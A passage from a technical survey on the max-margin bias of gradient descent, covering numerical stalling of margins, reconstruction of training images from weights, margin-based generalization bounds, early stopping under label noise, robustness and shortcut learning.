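These runs remain the standard reference. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, describes the observable sign of a max-margin bias as a normalized margin that keeps rising after the training error reaches zero, and cites Lyu and Li for the test. Gronich and Vardi also used MNIST in their more recent measurements of margins under Adam, as did *Flavors of Margin*.

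### Where ordinary arithmetic stops the growth

Standard 64-bit numbers cannot represent a loss of 10⁻⁸⁸¹. Lyu and Li tracked the logarithm of the loss instead, and computed each new loss relative to the previous epoch's. Without such measures, training can stall much earlier.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + exp(−m)). Once exp(−m) is small enough, the computer rounds 1 + exp(−m) to 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that raises the correct class's output. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) calls this "softmax collapse" and shows that it can prevent grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes this problem, called absorption, from underflow, in which exp(−m) itself rounds to zero.

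*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), from October, reports where the margin stalls in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 31, meaning that it had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 31. The ceiling on the unnormalized margin depends on the number format:

| Number format | Margin at which growth stalls | Loss at that margin |
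|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| 32 bits | 16.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 64 bits | 36.7 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

With a corrected loss function, the margin reached as high as 36.8 in all three formats. The training included weight decay, so these runs do not test whether gradient descent enlarges the margin without such a penalty. But they show that an ordinary 32-bit implementation can stop before reaching even the first row of Lyu and Li's table.

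One remedy in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that equals x + 1 for positive x and 1/(1 − x) for negative x. This gives the loss a polynomial tail, which lets training continue but means the max-margin theorems no longer apply.

### Margins of individual examples

A rising minimum margin leaves open whether the network's predictions settle down. Ji and Telgarsky followed the margins of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, where the margin of an image is the output for its correct class minus the largest other output. They used three networks:

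- a simplified AlexNet, an early convolutional design, without biases, which makes it homogeneous of degree 5;
- DenseNet-121, which has skip connections and biases;
- ResNet-18, which also has both.

They trained with stochastic gradient descent, without momentum or weight decay, until the loss was 10⁻⁸ or less, again dividing the step size by the loss. They plotted the margins against the logarithm of the inverse loss instead of the number of steps, because rapidly shrinking steps could otherwise make the margins appear to converge when training had only slowed down.

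The margins settled in the homogeneous AlexNet, as Ji and Telgarsky's theorem on directional convergence predicts for gradient flow, and also in the DenseNet, which the theorem does not cover. A nonhomogeneous network has no natural power of the weight norm by which to divide its margins, so for all three networks they divided every margin by the median nonnegative margin at that point in training. The plots therefore show that the margins approach fixed ratios to one another, but not whether the normalized margin is increasing, because multiplying every margin by the same number leaves the plot unchanged.

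### The unknown maximum

Nobody can compute the largest possible margin for a large network, because the hard-margin problem is nonconvex, so we don't know how close the measured margins come to it. The ReLU network that lost a neuron also had a rising smoothed margin late in training, but it ended at less than half of the best value. The margin of 11.8 × 10⁻⁴ that Lyu and Li measured could be nearly all of the maximum or a small fraction of it.

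*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) derives the maximum margin for some small algebraic tasks, such as modular addition. A network's smallest margin is never larger than a weighted average of its margins, so a good choice of averaging weights gives an upper limit for every network. Any network that reaches this limit is optimal. In the maximum-margin networks for modular addition, each hidden neuron responds to a single frequency, like the neurons that earlier studies had found in trained networks. This match supports margin maximization as an explanation of what those networks learned. But the theoretical link to training relies on a result about networks that minimize the loss with a vanishing penalty on the weights. It does not prove that gradient descent without a penalty finds the maximum-margin networks.

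Chizat and Bach compared training both layers of a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden neurons to training only its output layer. In theory, the limits of these two methods maximize different margins. In their data, the first two coordinates lie in one of nine small disks arranged in a square grid, and each disk has a random label. The remaining coordinates are noise, so the label depends only on the first two.

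In 15 dimensions, Chizat and Bach found that training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer across a range of training-set sizes. The same was true when they fixed the training set at 256 examples and varied the dimension. These results are averages over 20 runs. They fit the theory, in which only training both layers lets the network rely on a few neurons that respond to the two useful coordinates without incurring a heavy penalty. With no noise coordinates, the decision boundaries had straight pieces when both layers were trained and were smooth when only the output layer was. The comparison supports the predicted kinds of solution, but Chizat and Bach knew of no convex method for directly computing the best margin for two trained layers in high dimension.

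In another simulation, they started both layers from very large random weights, with a standard deviation of 40, and used small initial steps. The classifier first approached the max-margin solution of the kernel method obtained by treating the network as linear in its weights around their starting values. Much later, it moved to the max-margin solution for two trained layers. Anyone who stopped at the first plateau would have wrongly concluded that training maximized the kernel margin.

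### Recovering training images from the weights

The KKT conditions can be tested without knowing the maximum margin. At a KKT point, the weights satisfy θ = Σ_i λ_i ∇m_i(θ) with nonnegative coefficients λ_i. The margins m_i depend on the training images, so someone with only the weights can search for images that satisfy this equation. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) ran this search on three-layer ReLU networks trained on 500 images. One network separated vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, and another separated odd from even digits in MNIST.

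They trained each network with full-batch gradient descent for a million epochs, to a loss below 10⁻⁶. They then started from 1,000 random candidate images, half with each label, and adjusted the pixels and the coefficients λ_i to minimize the difference between the two sides of the equation, with penalties for negative coefficients and pixel values outside the valid range. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.1 million weights, each of which gives one equation, while 500 images and their coefficients amount to about 1.5 million unknowns.

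The search recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to recognize. The images it recovered well were on the margin, as the theory predicts, since λ_i is zero for all others. Haim and colleagues also recovered images from a non-homogeneous network, with biases in every hidden layer. Recovery became harder as the number of training images grew.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extends the method to more than two classes. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) applies it to small classifiers trained on the outputs of large pretrained models. This brings the test closer to modern practice, but the margin conditions apply only to the small classifier, not to the pretrained model.

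Successful recovery is good evidence that the trained weights nearly satisfy the KKT equation. It does not show that the margin is the largest possible, because suboptimal KKT points satisfy the same equation. A failed recovery is hard to interpret because the equation usually has solutions other than the true training set.

The earlier one-neuron network v max(0, u·x), with u = (1, 0) and v = 1, was trained on positive examples at (1, 2) and (1, −1). The same weights satisfy all the KKT conditions for the single example (1, 0), with λ = 1, and for the pair (1, 100) and (1, −100), with λ = ½ each. All these examples have a margin of exactly 1, so it is impossible to tell from the weights which set the network was trained on.

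In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove that examples can be merged and split in this way more generally. For a two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point, if the training inputs do not span the whole input space, there are alternative training sets arbitrarily far from the true one, with every point on the margin. In one experiment, they trained a network on 500 random points on a sphere and started the search from spheres of different radii. Every search satisfied the equation about equally well, with final objective values between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were farther from the real ones when the starting radius was wrong. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with a constant added to every pixel, and ran the search without a penalty on pixel values. When the constant was 0.5, the search recovered only vague features of a few images, and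 when it was 5, the search failed completely.

Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved the recovered images, but Refael and colleagues proved that, as a network gets closer to a KKT point, the alternative training sets can lie farther from the true one, which makes recovery less reliable. The difference may arise because Haim and colleagues used the valid range of pixel values in their search, while the theorem assumes no such prior knowledge. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) still treats it as an open question why the search should find the true training data at all.

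## What a larger margin does for predictions on new data

For linear classifiers, a larger margin gives a better guarantee on the test error. The corresponding guarantees for neural networks are usually too weak to be useful. The classifier with the largest margin can also do worse on new data than one from earlier in training.

### A bound for linear classifiers

The leave-one-out bound for the perceptron depends on the margin of the best possible classifier. In 1999, Peter Bartlett and John Shawe-Taylor proved a bound that depends on the margin of the classifier that training actually chose. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, give the sharpest version. Draw n training examples independently, with inputs of length at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every unit vector w whose training margins all exceed γ, for γ of at least 1/√n,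 satisfies

test error ≤ c · ( log(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + log(e/δ)/n )

where c is a fixed constant. At γ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the first term is 0.0079c, and doubling the margin lowers it to 0.0023c. The theorem leaves c unspecified, so it describes how the error scales and does not give an actual percentage. In 2020, Allan Grønlund and colleagues showed that for some data distributions a classifier with margin γ can really have an error this large, up to a constant factor.

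The dimension of the inputs drops out because a classifier with a large margin can tolerate rounding:

- Project w and all the inputs onto k random directions. If k is of order log(γ²n)/γ², this changes nearly every margin by at most γ/4, whatever the original dimension.
- Round the projected w to a point on a grid, which changes nearly every margin by at most another γ/4. The grid has only about exp(Ck) relevant points, for some constant C.
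- A single fixed classifier with a test error above ε has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ exp(−εn) of fitting all n examples. Adding this up over the grid gives exp(Ck − εn), which becomes small once ε exceeds Ck/n.

Substituting the value of k gives the first term of the bound.

The full theorem also allows a fraction τ of the training examples to have margins below γ. The bound then grows by τ, a term of order √(τ log(e/τ)/(γ²n)), and a smaller term that depends on δ. A few examples near the boundary therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly, although they alone can determine the max-margin direction.

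### A bound for networks

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a similar bound for networks with any number of classes, where the margin is again the gap between the correct output and the largest other one. For a ReLU network with weight matrices A_1, …, A_L, the bound uses the spectral complexity

R = Π_i ‖A_i‖_σ · ( Σ_i (‖A_i‖_{2,1}/‖A_i‖_σ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

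Here ‖A‖_σ is the spectral norm, and ‖A‖_{2,1} adds up the lengths of the matrix's rows, each of which holds the incoming weights of one unit. If W is the largest layer width and the inputs have length 1, then with high probability the test error is at most the fraction of training examples with margins of γ or less, plus a term of order

R log W/(γ√n)

and a smaller term that doesn't depend on the network. The proof again replaces the weights with a nearby choice from a finite list, one layer at a time. Each later layer can multiply the resulting error by up to its spectral norm, which is where the product in R comes from.

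This bound is loose. No margin can exceed √2 times the product of the spectral norms, so that product cancels when we calculate the bound's smallest possible value. Suppose a network has five layers of width 1,000, is trained on 50,000 examples, and has a ratio ‖A‖_{2,1}/‖A‖_σ of about 32 in every layer (the ratio can be as high as 1,000). Ignoring constants, the term above is then at least 7.7, even for the largest possible margin. Since an error rate is never above 1, the bound gives no information until there are about 3 million examples.

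Bartlett and colleagues instead used the bound to make comparisons. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, and the raw margins were similar. After they divided the margins by the network's spectral complexity, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. MNIST had much larger normalized margins than CIFAR-10, which fits its reputation as an easy dataset. The bound can therefore distinguish between tasks even when the networks have the same number of weights. Weight decay hardly changed the margins.

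The comparison works less well within a single training run. Lyu and Li found that as their MNIST network's normalized margin grew 21-fold, its test accuracy went from 99.3% to 99.1%, and test accuracy also changed little on CIFAR-10. They measured the margin relative to the layers' Euclidean norms rather than R, but they saw the same gap between theory and experiment and didn't explain it. They suggested that other definitions of the margin might track test error better.

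### When only a few directions matter

Chizat and Bach obtained a more informative result for infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks, because they could estimate how large the maximum margin is. Project the inputs onto r dimensions, choosing the projection that keeps examples of different classes as far apart as possible, and let Δ be the smallest distance that remains between the classes. If no input is longer than R, the max-margin classifier under the variation norm has a test error of at most about

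C(r)/√n · (R/Δ)^((r+3)/2)

plus small terms. (The exact exponent is slightly larger.) The full input dimension d does not appear in the exponent. For the kernel classifier that results from training only the output layer, the same bound holds only with r = d.

In the 15-dimensional data used in the experiments, only two coordinates determine the label, and R/Δ is at most about 15.5. At that value, the power of R/Δ in the bound is roughly 950 for the network and 5 × 10¹⁰ for the kernel classifier. The proof first shows that a network can achieve a good margin using only neurons that ignore the irrelevant coordinates, and then applies a standard margin bound.

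Even 950 is far too large to explain good performance from 256 examples, so the comparison is more useful than the number. Chizat and Bach also note that the error can fall exponentially in this setting, which is faster than the 1/√n rate. The guarantee applies to the max-margin classifier, and whether training reaches that classifier depends on their convergence assumptions.

### Classifiers that succeed without a useful bound

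All these bounds rely on uniform convergence, meaning that they hold for every classifier in some class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed linear classifiers and networks for which this approach must fail. Gradient descent reaches a test error below ε, yet two-sided uniform convergence can only bound the gap between training and test error by a number above 1 − ε. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent would output.

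A simplified linear case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are n = 100 examples, and each one, multiplied by its label, has the form z_i = (s, ξ_i), where s is a weak signal that all examples share and ξ_i is a random noise vector of length 1 in D dimensions. Let s² = 1/(2n) and D = 1 million. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the max-margin direction is close to the sum of the examples, w = (ns, Σ ξ_i).

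- On a training example, the margin before normalization is about ns² + 1 = 1.5.
- On a new example, it is ns² = 0.5, give or take about √(n/D) = 0.01, so w is almost always right.
- If we reverse the noise in every training example, we get a dataset that was just as likely to occur, and w has a margin of about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on all of it.

A two-sided bound that covers w must hold for most datasets, including ones like the reversed dataset. On that dataset, w gets every example wrong even though its test error is near zero, so the bound must allow a gap of almost 100% between training and test error.

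One-sided margin bounds do no better in this example. The normalized margin γ of w is about √(1.5/n), so γ²n is about 1.5. If the signal weakens as 1/√n, γ²n stays at that value as n grows, and Larsen and Schalburg's bound never improves. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) proves more generally that, for a linear problem of this kind, any bound proportional to a power of 1/γ has a substantial probability of staying above a fixed constant, even for the max-margin classifier.

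This failure happens because a bound that covers all classifiers with similar margins must also cover (−0.1ns, Σ ξ_i). This classifier has 77% of the largest possible margin, but it gives the signal a small weight of the wrong sign and gets almost every new example wrong.

These results challenge an explanation, not the max-margin classifier itself, which predicts very well in the example. They are also compatible with Grønlund and colleagues' lower bound, which concerns the worst data distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in general but may still fail to explain how a particular algorithm performs on a particular distribution. Telgarsky replies that the negative results seem to consider worst-case behavior, and that the classical approach could still work for simple models on reasonable data. But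 Telgarsky concedes that classes of low-norm networks describe gradient descent poorly, except perhaps near the starting weights.

### Good margins long before the limit

The 1/log t convergence rate raises a practical problem for any explanation based on the max-margin limit, because real training stops long before reaching it. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, shows that linear classifiers don't need to reach it. Suppose some unit vector has a margin of at least γ on every example the data source can produce, and no input is longer than 1. Then with high probability, gradient flow on n training examples has, at every time T, a test error of at most order

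1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²n)

up to logarithmic factors. The error falls until T is about n and then stays near the best level that any method could guarantee.

The proof takes a few lines. Let ε be the current average exponential loss, and let u be the max-margin direction. The vector (log(1/ε)/γ)u has a loss of at most ε. Since the loss is convex, gradient flow from zero has never moved away from this vector, so the current weights are at most twice as long as it is. At most a fraction p of the examples can have a loss of ε/p or more, and the rest have margins above log(p/ε). Dividing by the length of the weights gives a normalized margin of more than

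(γ/2) · (1 − log(1/p)/log(1/ε))

on all but a fraction p of the examples.

For γ = 0.01 and T = 10⁸, the loss is at most 1/(γ²T) = 10⁻⁴, so at least 99% of the examples have margins above γ/4. The general 1/log T bound on the direction would guarantee positive margins only once T reaches about exp(1/γ), or 10⁴³. Shamir proves similar results for gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent.

### Noisy labels and early stopping

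Shamir's guarantee assumes that no labels are wrong. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study noisy labels instead. The inputs are Gaussian, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w*·x)) for some fixed w*, so even the best classifier mislabels a constant fraction of inputs. The training data are still separable if the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. Gradient descent then eventually fits every label, including those that are wrong by chance.

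Without early stopping, the predicted probabilities of gradient descent go to 0 or 1, and its test loss goes to infinity. For every problem of this kind, gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time has a test loss that approaches the best possible value as n grows, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

Unlike the loss, the error rate does not depend on the length of the weights, but it can also get worse. Wu and colleagues study problems where a few features determine the label probabilities and the dimension is of order n log n, where n is the number of training examples. With high probability, every classifier that fits all the training labels then has an error rate above the optimum by at least order 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to 10¹². An early-stopped classifier needs only polynomially many examples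 to reach a given excess error.

Early stopping works for a reason similar to the idea in Shamir's proof. By the time gradient descent from zero matches the training loss of any comparison vector, its weights are at most about twice as long as that vector. If we stop when the training loss is about the same as that of w*, we get a short weight vector that has not yet fit the errors. Stopping after t steps also resembles adding an explicit weight penalty of strength 1/(ηt), where η is the step size. The two solutions are never more than 45 degrees apart.

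These theorems compare the max-margin limit with the best possible stopping time, which depends on the unknown w* and would have to be estimated in practice, for instance from held-out data. The results are consistent with work on benign overfitting, which shows that max-margin classifiers can fit noisy labels and still predict well under certain conditions. The earlier example with a shared signal suggests why the dimension D matters. Memorizing n examples through their individual noise disturbs a new prediction by about √(n/D). This disturbance is negligible when D is much larger than n, but when D is of order n log n, it is about 1/√(log n), the same order as the lower bound of Wu and colleagues.

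### Robustness to small changes in the input

For a linear classifier, the normalized margin is the distance from the nearest training example to the boundary, so the max-margin classifier tolerates the largest changes to its training inputs. For a homogeneous network, we can only say that

distance to the boundary ≥ normalized margin of the example / β

where β is a Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which the output of the normalized network can change as the input moves. For fully connected ReLU networks, β is at most 1. A larger normalized margin improves this lower bound, but the actual distance could stay the same.

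To test whether robustness improves, Lyu and Li attacked their MNIST network at five points during training, using a standard method that searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Longer training made the network noticeably more robust on both training and test images, though on test images the improvement appeared only for changes of length above about 0.2, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Between a loss of 10⁻¹²⁰ and the final 10⁻⁸⁸¹, the normalized margin more than doubled, but robustness improved little or not at all for some sizes of change. Lyu and Li suggest that β may also have changed during training.

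Margin maximization can also select a network that is much less robust than necessary. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Gal Vardi, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir prove this for two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly perpendicular inputs. Small changes to the inputs can flip the predictions of every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, although robust networks can fit the same data.

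The weakness is easiest to see in a linear classifier. With m perpendicular examples of length √d, the max-margin direction is the sum of the examples multiplied by their labels, and each example is √(d/m) from the boundary. For d = 10,000 and m = 1,000, that distance is about 3.2, while examples with opposite labels are about 141 apart. No linear classifier can keep all the examples farther from its boundary, but a ReLU network could, by treating each example separately. The proof shows that KKT networks are still weak in the same direction as the linear classifier. Moving an input in that direction raises the input to every hidden neuron with a positive output weight and lowers it for every neuron with a negative one.

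Whether gradient flow finds a robust classifier depends on the data and the activation function. Hancheng Min and René Vidal proved in 2025 that it does for certain clustered data if the network uses a polynomial version of ReLU, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026).

Smorodinsky and colleagues themselves ask how long gradient descent takes when the limit is robust. Their network has two neurons,

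max(0, w1x + b1) − max(0, w2x + b2)

and two training points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. In the limit the boundary is at 0, as far as possible from both points. They prove that for almost every start with an average exponential loss below 0.5 and a constant step size of at most 0.5, the distance from the boundary to 0 shrinks only like 1/log t. Eventually each neuron responds only to its own point, and the boundary is at

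(b2 − b1)/(w1 − w2)

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initialization, while the denominator grows like log t. The second weight in the two-point linear example behaves the same way.

Of 10,000 runs with a standard random initialization, 2,368 fitted both points, and in about a tenth of those the numerator approached at least 1. In those runs, it would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the center. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow, but with a numerator of 1, the boundary is about 0.07 from the center once the number of steps times the step size reaches one million. The network then has about 93% of the best possible robustness.

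### Features that are easy to use but unreliable

A classifier can also have a large margin because it relies on a cue that matches the label in most of the training data. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) attributes this to the norm of the weights. Fitting every example with reliable features alone requires a larger norm as the training set grows. A classifier that uses the cue for most examples needs the reliable features only for the few exceptions, so it can reach a margin of 1 with a smaller norm.

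*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows that this can happen even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. The following linear example is similar. After multiplication by the label, each of 1,001 training examples has three parts:

- a stable feature, which always equals 1;
- a shortcut, which equals 10 on 1,000 examples and −10 on the remaining one;
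- individual noise of length 10, perpendicular to everything else.

The stable feature alone gives a normalized margin of 1, while the max-margin classifier has a normalized margin of about 4.6. On a typical example, the shortcut contributes 0.95 to a total margin of 1 and the stable feature only 0.05. The classifier memorizes the exception through the noise in that example. A new example on which the shortcut disagrees with the label has a margin of about 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, so the classifier gets it wrong. The same happens with ten exceptions instead of one.

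In the paper's experiment, too, the trained model used the shortcut for most examples and memorized the rest. Its accuracy fell below 50% on test data where the shortcut was no longer reliable. The training loss was about 10⁻⁹, so incomplete training was not the cause.

How strongly gradient descent favors the shortcut depends on the shortcut's scale. If the shortcut equals ±0.1 instead of ±10, the stable feature supplies about 90% of a typical example's margin, the shortcut about 1%, and the example's own noise the rest. A large feature produces a large margin with little weight, so gradient descent favors it whether or not it will remain reliable.

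The optimizer also matters, because it determines which norm the margin is relative to. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares gradient descent with spectral descent on matrices that combine a shared signal with noise specific to each example, which is useful only for memorizing that example's label. In one experiment with 100 examples, 45% of them mislabeled, both methods fitted every label after a single step. When the noise matrices shared a singular direction, spectral descent predicted clean test labels almost perfectly, while gradient descent did little better than chance. When the singular directions differed, gradient descent did much better than spectral descent.

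Because spectral descent gives every singular direction the same size, noise that fills only one direction cannot outweigh the signal. Noise that fills 100 directions does outweigh it, and the signal's share of the weights shrinks over time to a small value. Braun and colleagues prove that in some of these cases, spectral descent predicts better after its first step, which already fits all the training labels, than in the limit. They could not prove this only from the fact that the limit has the largest spectral margin, because several weight directions with different test errors can tie for that margin.
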